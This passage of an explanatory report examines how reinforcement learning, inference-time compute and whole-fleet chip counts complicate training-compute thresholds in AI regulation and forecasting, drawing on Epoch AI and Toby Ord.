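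Only two models on the list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶, and the one for Claude Opus 4 is more speculative. Outside estimates can be very uncertain. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, below the American threshold, while the estimate that Mertens and colleagues used is about sixty times higher.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a median projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, though its scenarios for 2030 range from 61 to 528.

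A threshold tied to the frontier would stay manageable for much longer. Epoch AI expects only about 11 notable models released in 2030 to use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. This is a strong practical argument for Hooker's moving threshold. However, developers would no longer know the exact limit when planning a run, because it would depend on what competitors did.

### Revenue, capability and inference

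All these rules apply to training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's non-statutory code, and found that none imposes a duty on inference, although developers can now make a model more capable by using more compute when it answers. Ansari did not cover the American states, but the definitions in California and New York also count only training compute.

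State legislators have added a test of the developer's size. California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and explicitly counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliated companies, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

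The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a threshold of $100 million in training costs and also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes with legislators, and the amended act uses California's revenue figure instead of training costs.

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold protects small companies more reliably than a FLOP threshold, which costs less to reach as chips get cheaper. But revenue measures a company's ability to bear the regulatory burden and provides no information about the model. A well-funded start-up with no product to sell could train the largest model in the world and avoid the heavier duties.

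The federal government has moved furthest from using compute as a threshold. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, asks companies to submit "covered frontier models" for voluntary review before release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to identify these models by their performance on classified tests of hacking ability. These tests measure a danger directly, as Hooker wanted, but a company can't calculate the result while it is still planning a training run.

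## How reinforcement learning unsettled the count

When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which did far better than its predecessor, probably with only a small amount of extra training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and the usual way of counting FLOP works badly for it.

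### What reasoning training does with compute

Pretraining uses text that already exists, while in reasoning training the model writes its own training material.

1. The model receives a problem whose answer someone can check, such as a mathematics question or a programming task with automatic tests.
2. It writes several attempts, each of which may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning.
3. A checker scores the attempts. It can be a simple program or, where no program can judge the answer, another AI model.
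4. The computer adjusts the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.
5. The updated model starts on new problems.

Reinforcement learning takes 8 FLOP per parameter for each token, 2 to generate it and 6 to learn from it, compared with 6 in pretraining. Some methods also run each attempt through an older copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far. This adds another 2, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* counts 8 to 10.

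DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented early case. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* reports an estimate that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's base model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so

8 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP,

which matches the published estimate and is nearly twice what GPT-3 took in total.

Failed attempts can account for most of the compute used in reinforcement learning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training with hard problems, notes that if a model needs R tries to produce one correct solution, generating those tries takes 2 × R FLOP per parameter per token. If a model solves a problem once in 50 tries and learns only from the success, generating the attempts takes 100 FLOP per parameter per token and the update takes 6. Two developers could train on the same number of correct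 solutions, yet one could use many times more compute because it chose harder problems.

### Why these operations are harder to count

An outsider can apply the rule of six knowing only the numbers of parameters and tokens. To estimate the compute used in reinforcement learning, they also need to know how many problems the developer used, how many attempts the model made at each and how long the attempts were.

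Microsoft disclosed most of the figures needed to estimate the reinforcement learning compute for Phi-4-reasoning, a model with 14 billion parameters. Training ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, for a total of about 46,000 attempts. Microsoft didn't give their average length, so Epoch AI assumed 10,000 tokens, the midpoint of a chart. Using the pretraining rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it estimated about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the true average was 3,000 tokens, the total would be less than a third of that estimate.

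Estimating compute from chip-hours instead of tokens brings other problems. Nvidia reported that reinforcement learning for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100-hours. At the chip's 16-bit speed and 30 percent utilization, that comes to 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. But Nvidia generated the attempts with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast, and the 30 percent figure comes from ordinary large training runs.

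Even developers have to estimate training compute. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on two language models, applies the European Commission's hardware method to each stage of training. The report separately lists the 32 additional Nvidia B200 chips that ran a model to judge answers during each stage of reinforcement learning. For the larger model, the developers based their utilization figures on measurements from training the smaller one.

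The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes experiments that put the same data into both pretraining and reinforcement learning. All the runs share a stream of 20 billion pretraining tokens, so the researchers subtract the compute used on that stream and compare what remains. This works when one team designs every run, but an outsider comparing two companies' models has no shared stream to subtract.

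### How the proportions changed

On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written for experts, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent at its highest effort setting. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1 scored 95 percent. The best guess of Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers is that the reasoning training behind these gains took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, though they aren't certain that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

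Using the same compute for more pretraining would have achieved very little. At the rate Mertens and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro, 10 percent more compute would raise a score of 48 percent by less than one point, and reaching 77 percent would take roughly 40 times the compute. These figures are only a guide, because the rate comes from a different test. Some of o1's gain also came from the compute it used while answering, which a count of training FLOP leaves out.

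OpenAI said that o3, released four months after o1, used ten times as much training compute. The chart it showed almost certainly measured only reasoning training, because the earliest version on it used a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of the problems on a hard mathematics exam. No model could do that with so little pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning compute grows tenfold every three to five months, which is 250-fold to 10,000-fold a year. The evidence for this rate is thin because it depends heavily on the single jump from o1 to o3.

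While reasoning training was small, it could grow enormously without much effect on a model's total compute. The table takes pretraining as 100 units.

| Reasoning compute at the start | Total at the start | Total after a tenfold increase in reasoning compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 10 | 110 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |

In the first row, total compute grew by only 9 percent, well within the error of any estimate, during the most important change in training methods for years. In the last row, another tenfold increase in reasoning compute would take as much compute as training a much larger model, so growth at that speed had to end soon. If o1 used as much reasoning compute as R1, then o3, released in April 2025, used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eightieth of Grok 4's total. If reasoning compute had kept growing tenfold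 every four months while the largest runs grew fivefold a year, it would have caught up in about ten months, in early 2026.

At least one developer reported passing that point on schedule. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes programming tools, announced in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same base model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base. For Composer 2.5, which starts from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, Cursor put 85 percent of the compute into further training and reinforcement learning. If the other 15 percent is Moonshot's own training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot. European rules treat a company that adapts a model as its provider at one-third of the original compute. The 85 percent probably includes extra pretraining on code,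 so the share for reinforcement learning alone is smaller.

Cursor is unusual because it adapts other companies' models to one kind of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published such a split for their leading models. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that the data supplier Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning, but Scale AI sells that service, and demand for training problems doesn't measure FLOP. At the other extreme is the open model EngGPT2, for which post-training took well under 1 percent of training compute. Pretraining could therefore account for anywhere from about 15 percent to more than 99 percent of a 2026 model's training compute.

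### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was OpenAI's attempt to keep scaling up pretraining. GPT-5 followed that August and was better for many purposes, including programming. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. No earlier numbered GPT model had used less than its immediate predecessor.

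Epoch AI estimated that the new reasoning techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. It illustrated this with round numbers:

- older methods: $200 million of pretraining + $2 million of post-training = $202 million
- reasoning training: $20 million of pretraining + $2 million of post-training = $22 million

The two models would perform about equally well, but one would cost a ninth as much to train. These figures aren't estimates of what OpenAI paid, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and that the saving varies between benchmarks.

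The sums explain how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 or use the compute it saved for more reasoning training. Epoch AI attributes this to a shortage of time. Reasoning training requires many experiments and a large supply of good problems, and experiments are slower on a bigger model because it has to generate every attempt at a problem. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI may also have wanted a smaller model because it is cheaper to run.

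OpenAI was also short of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025. Had OpenAI kept increasing training compute a hundredfold with each generation, GPT-5 would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which would have occupied around half of those chips for three months. OpenAI needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

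SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. If it is true, 18 months of progress in the company's main models came entirely from post-training, and a chart of their pretraining compute would be flat.

The same change affected the rest of the industry. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, according to Epoch AI. The fivefold annual growth trend for the largest training runs implies an increase of about 56 times over the same period. This gap was possible because the largest models were no longer clearly the best. Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, exceeded three times GPT-4's compute without clearly outperforming the leading models. Forecasters who plotted the largest runs were still tracking a real trend,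 but it was less closely related to the models people regarded as the state of the art.

### Whether GPT-6 returned to the trend

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because developers could not keep tripling post-training compute cheaply once it took up a large part of the budget, and new data centres would allow bigger runs. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that shortages of good data could prevent this. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, held a similar view. He wrote that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns", where each further tenfold increase in compute brings a steady but modest gain.

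OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark, who described the training run as the company's largest in scale and the model as its first pretrained on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same chip figure in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* but said the company wouldn't discuss the model's internal details. OpenAI hasn't published the run's FLOP count or length.

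The number of chips still limits how much compute the training could have used. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), the head of Nvidia said the GPUs were from its Blackwell generation. Each Blackwell chip performs about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilization perform about 10²⁰ a second.

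| Training compute to match | FLOP | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | about 1 week |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 2 months |
| The size You didn't expect before 2027 | 10²⁷ | about 4 months |
| Growth of 5 times a year from Grok 4 | 3 × 10²⁷ | over 11 months |

GPT-6 therefore almost certainly used more compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI predicted, unless its estimate for GPT-4.5 is far too low. But to match the old trend of fivefold growth, Astra would have had to train for most of a year, or on many more chips than OpenAI has mentioned. The next run may come closer, since Nvidia's chief executive says there are plans for 400,000 chips.

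Clark also said that OpenAI's tests during pretraining indicated a larger improvement from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. This suggests that pretraining at a larger scale is again producing worthwhile gains, though the only evidence is OpenAI's own unpublished tests.

### Compute spent on other models

Even a correct count of a developer's reinforcement learning compute would leave out compute that improves a model without being used to train or run it. Epoch AI and the DeepMind researchers identify three such uses.

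In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. It needed so little compute because Google had already trained BERT. Including the teacher's training raises DistilBERT's total to 103 percent of BERT's compute, which is 34 times as much, and either total is defensible. Meta also distilled its small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger model, Behemoth.

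Developers also train models on synthetic data, text written by other models. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text with GPT-4o took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, an unusually high share. Moonshot had models write practice environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes.

When a simple program can't score answers in reinforcement learning, a reward model does. Training one may require millions of sample answers, and the reward model then has to run throughout the main model's training. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

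| Use of compute | Epoch AI's estimates | Biden's order | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and post-training | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Not counted | Not counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Not counted | Not usually counted |
| Reward models | Not counted | Not counted | Unclear |

Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers thought that regulators' counts left out reward models entirely. But the developers in *Thomson* presumably read the rules more broadly, because they included the chips that ran their judge model when they applied the EU method.

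Leaving out these uses of compute distorts comparisons, especially between reasoning models. Phi-4-reasoning's reinforcement learning took less than 0.01 percent of its pretraining compute, yet the model scored impressively. But Microsoft had first trained it on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia had used solutions from DeepSeek-R1 to train Nemotron. Both companies got part of the benefit of reasoning training that other developers had done.

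Counting everything also has drawbacks. If phi-4's total included the compute used to train GPT-4o, a model with 14 billion parameters would appear to be among the largest of its time by training compute. If every student's total included its teacher's, adding up the industry's training compute would count each popular teacher many times. The right rule depends on the purpose. A count of the compute one developer used should leave the teacher out, while an explanation of why a small model performs so well should include it. Astra raises the same problem at the frontier, because earlier models played a major role in supervising its training and OpenAI hasn't said how much compute that took.

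### A change in the value of compute, or a broken ranking

Reasoning training may simply have changed, for a few years, how much a FLOP added to a model's capabilities. In Epoch AI's illustrative calculations, the first $2 million of reasoning training replaced $180 million of pretraining, 90 times its own cost. Epoch AI also estimated that tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining. For a developer spending $2 million on post-training and $20 million on pretraining, an extra $4 million of post-training would then be at least as useful as an extra $40 million of pretraining, a ratio of at least 10 to 1. That minimum falls to 1 to 1 when a developer spends $20 million on each, so the advantage of reasoning training shrinks as developers use more of it.

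On this view, o1 was a better recipe, like Chinchilla's. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* describes it as a major algorithmic innovation rather than the product of much more compute. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, because developers had only just begun to scale it up. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, agrees that the gains came from a very low base, but argues that further increases of that size will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin and that developers have probably become much more efficient at it since o1 and o3. If Ord is right, a FLOP of reinforcement learning could end up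 worth less than a FLOP of pretraining.

The alternative is that pretraining compute and reinforcement learning compute can't sensibly be added at all. The best evidence comes from the chess experiments in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Researchers trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, first on records of human games and then by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of the two. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as total compute grew. Models with more pretraining also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

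Two models with the same total compute can therefore perform differently if their developers divided it differently. Which one does better can also depend on the test. Reinforcement learning consistently helped when a model had one try at each puzzle. When it had 16 tries and needed only one success, the gains were smaller, and extra pretraining was often the better use of the same compute. The researchers could still predict a model's performance after reinforcement learning from its pretraining loss, and they found a similar pattern in a billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. But they needed to know the compute for each stage, not just the total.

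Results from chess models this small can't show what happens at 10²⁶ FLOP, and both accounts fit the evidence so far. How much the problem matters depends on how the compute figure is used. A tenfold change in the value of compute shifts a trend growing fivefold a year by about 17 months. That error is modest over a record that goes back to 2010, and a forecaster could correct for it as a one-time gain in algorithmic efficiency. But it can reverse the order of two models released six months apart, as it did with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

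Reporting pretraining and reinforcement learning separately would fix part of this, and *Thomson* shows that developers can do it. But the companies with the largest runs would have to do the same, and they already withhold the simpler figures. Epoch AI and the DeepMind writers still think regulators can use total compute as a filter, because the most capable models will probably continue to come from developers near the top of the spending range. They add that even this use will become less reliable if the compute that regulators count accounts for less and less of what improves a model.

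## How inference-time compute separated capability from training

Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning would still omit the compute a model uses after training. Developers now offer one trained model at several effort settings, which control how much reasoning it writes before it answers. The parameters and training compute are the same at every setting, but benchmark scores can differ by tens of points.

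An answer with 30 times as much reasoning takes about 30 times the compute. GPT-3's training run used as much compute as generating about 900 million short answers, or about 30 million answers 30 times as long.

### One model, many scores

Accuracy usually rises with the logarithm of the compute used for an answer. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from about 20 to about 80 percent as inference compute grew a hundredfold. That is roughly 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Ord found nearly the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of the AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

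Scores cannot keep rising in a straight line with inference compute, because they stop at 100 percent, and some models level off well before that. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, plots cost against score and draws a line through each model's results at different effort settings. On its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, these lines typically flatten as reasoning time grows.

A user can also let the model try a problem many times. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time would have an 81 percent chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries. But someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and real tries aren't independent. A model fails some problems on every try, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed.

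The number of attempts also affects the cost of a score. On the ARC-AGI puzzles, OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 a task. A year later, GPT-5.2 cost about $12 a task, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

Capability also depends on the harness, the software that passes the model each new situation, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work it can still see. The harness matters a lot on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments where it must work out the goal as well as reach it. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and its history was condensed when it grew too long. The model scored roughly three times as high with a sixth of the output tokens, since it no longer had to work everything out again at each move.

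ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two widely different results for OpenAI's next flagship model.

| Effort setting | Harness | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | Standard: the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| High | Provider Adapter: the model keeps its earlier reasoning, and long histories are condensed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

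The lower effort setting scored 37 points higher and cost about a quarter less. The harness also changed, so the table can't isolate the effect of effort, but extra effort rarely lowers a score and the harness probably accounts for the gap. Each harness therefore has its own curve of score against compute. A legal threshold based on training compute treats both results the same, and the laws place no duties on inference.

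François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, accepts that developers will use different settings. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows general settings that every customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported, but not harnesses built for the benchmark.

### Ord's exchange rate

A second panel in OpenAI's o1 announcement plotted the same AIME accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning. In October 2025, Ord compared the two panels to see which use of compute raised accuracy more. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but a later version with relative numbers confirmed that each panel covered a hundredfold range.

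1. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent.
2. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, which Ord read as half the slope.
3. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

In general, multiplying inference compute by I raises capability as much as multiplying reinforcement learning compute by I², so using ten times the reinforcement learning compute gives about the same gain as using three times the inference compute.

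The exact figure depends on how the line is extended. A straight line from 33 to 66 percent would reach a 60-point gain after about a 4,300-fold increase. An S-shaped curve, which flattens near 0 and 100 percent, gives almost exactly 10,000. Ord checked his figure against OpenAI's chart for o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from about 26 to 88 percent.

Ord also compared successive models. On one of OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts for a model with ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. He thinks this would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed one, and GPT-5 may have improved for other reasons.

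To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord used two earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute. By his rule, matching one of those steps would take a thousand squared, or a million, times the reinforcement learning compute. This is the least certain number in the argument, because it combines his chart readings with estimates from before reasoning models existed. Using the 4,300-fold figure instead lowers the million to about 300,000.

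A company whose reinforcement learning already takes as much compute as pretraining could not reach either number. Ord estimated that by late 2025 developers had increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, because they had started from so little. Another millionfold increase would multiply the whole cost by a million. Ord calculated that for Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, the company would need five data centres as large as the one it had for every chip it used, and five years of the world's electricity to run them.

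Ord therefore expected at most another jump or two from cheap reinforcement learning, and thought most later gains would require longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every customer, but longer reasoning costs more each time someone uses the model. If better performance takes 30 times as many tokens, selling to more people doesn't reduce the extra cost of each answer.

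### How much of the gain came from longer reasoning

Earlier that month, Ord had estimated how much of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from longer answers. He used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and assumed Anthropic had built it on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each test, he plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, then measured how far below that line the older model scored at its own answer length. He attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer reasoning.

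| Test | Gain at the same answer length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard school mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (expert science questions) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had used the same data to suggest that training and inference each accounted for about half of the improvement. They compared the older model with the new one when its reasoning mode was off, and attributed the whole difference to training. But even with reasoning off, the new model wrote answers about twice as long, so some of that difference came from extra inference.

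The shares are easy to misread because the long answers and the training worked together. Reinforcement learning taught Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and the older model might have gained little from the extra tokens. Ord's figures measure how much of the improvement disappears when the model has to answer briefly. The figures come from one pair of models, and outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis for later generations because their gains combine reinforcement learning with other improvements.

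### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026, Epoch AI agreed with much of this. When a model can already solve a task with enough reasoning, more inference often seems a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also make new tasks possible, including many of METR's, but it does so largely by letting models work productively for longer, which again costs money at each use.

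Epoch AI disputed how long the burden lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used around 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million to reach that score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI roughly estimated that such costs generally fall by 5 to 10 times a year. At the faster rate, a task that an AI system first performs for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

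The price is falling because developers distil large models into smaller ones, write more efficient software to run them, and buy better chips. They also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI warned that very small models may never be good at general work, and that distilled models do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so the measured fall in price may be overstated.

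It also argued that Ord's data on reinforcement learning were thin, since he read slopes off a few points on unlabelled charts. The labelled version of the o1 chart partly answers that complaint. A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training method. In one study, Scaled RL had more than twice the slope of the common method GRPO on comparable tests. If OpenAI had made a similar improvement since o1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would improve results as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and Ord's factor of 10,000 would fall to 100. That study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the trade-off between training and inference can change.

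### What each account predicts

Ord's account predicts that the best scores will keep coming from the longest and most expensive answers, and that further large increases in reinforcement learning will bring disappointing gains. Epoch AI's account predicts that any given score will be available a year later at a fifth to a tenth of the price. Both can be true. At Epoch AI's rate of price decline, a capability that needs 100 times the usual inference becomes affordable after two to three years, but by then the best models will be doing harder tasks at a new high price.

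Later price data support Epoch AI on how fast prices fall. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they were falling by a factor of 13 a year, although estimates vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving a problem fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on a set of mathematics problems but only 3.23 a year on the AIME.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried several limits on spending per task and found that the length of tasks AI systems could complete still doubled about every three months. This suggests that recent progress did not come mainly from spending more on each task. But the systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make long tasks look cheaper than they are.

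Falling prices don't necessarily reduce the industry's total spending. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the world's capacity to serve tokens was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand was growing about 10-fold. Chip rental prices had also risen about 30 percent that year, reversing at least one of the trends that usually make AI cheaper.

Ord's forecast also assumed that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's larger pretraining run for GPT-6 Astra makes that assumption less certain. If such runs keep producing better models, developers won't have to rely on inference as heavily as he expected.

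### Counting a company's whole fleet

Forecasters who can't tell how a company divides its compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments and inference can instead count all the compute it uses. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a minority of research budgets, so this total also includes spending that a final-run figure misses. On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Users explorer, which estimates total compute use for five American developers.

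The explorer counts the chips a developer uses, regardless of who owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, while Google and Meta own huge fleets and devote only part of them to frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains the unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), which measures speed, unlike training compute. A chip's H100e value is the number of 8-bit operations it can perform each second, divided by the figure for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, therefore count as 2.3 million H100e.

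The calculation for OpenAI starts from its electricity use. The company disclosed using 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold, after a delay of up to half a year for installation. The mix matters because a gigawatt can run about 690,000 H100s, or enough of the newer GB200 chips to equal 1.2 million H100s.

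Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range, draws random values many times, and reports the median and the middle 90 percent of the results. The table gives its estimates for December 2025.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's fleet and a guessed share |
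| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A rival's estimate of its power use |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's fleet and a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

The estimates vary greatly in quality. For OpenAI, a separate calculation from its reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending in 2025 gives 1.64 million, close to the main estimate. But for the end of 2024, the same check gives 506,000, compared with a main estimate of 384,000. Anthropic's figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

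The figures for Google and Meta depend mostly on judgement. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses 35 percent of that half and 57 percent of the other, which comes to 46 percent of roughly 3.4 million H100e. For Meta, it assumes that about half the fleet goes to frontier AI and the rest to work such as choosing posts and advertisements, but it calls its range for that share "pretty rough".

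One training run accounts for a small share of the computing a company like OpenAI can do. The chips OpenAI had in December 2025, running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, would perform about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, more than forty times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Research and serving customers

The total doesn't separate the compute that improves models from the compute that serves customers. Epoch AI used reported spending to estimate this split for OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on serving customers, so nearly three-quarters went to research and development. In 2025, the split was roughly even. Applying these shares to OpenAI's year-end fleets suggests that its research compute roughly tripled during 2025 while its whole fleet grew 4.5-fold.

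Outsiders can make a similar division for few other companies. Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, but this breakdown relies on press reports of the company's own projections. For Google and Meta, the explorer offers only indirect evidence. The estimates also differ in what they count. Anthropic's includes its models running on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services, while OpenAI's leaves out the compute Microsoft used to run OpenAI models. Epoch AI thinks such accounting choices could change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent.

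### Whole fleets as an indicator

Forecasters valued training compute for its long record, but the explorer's estimates go back only to the end of 2023. Even OpenAI's growth, from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100e, is based on three data points. Epoch AI hasn't yet covered the Chinese developers, although it wants to include any that compete on capability with less compute.

H100e is a fixed unit, but it describes only part of what a chip does. Memory and the links between chips also limit how fast chips run large models. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists a new Inference Performance Index, from November 2026, that accounts for both. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. A forecaster following H100e would have missed much of the growth in the capacity that matters most for long reasoning.

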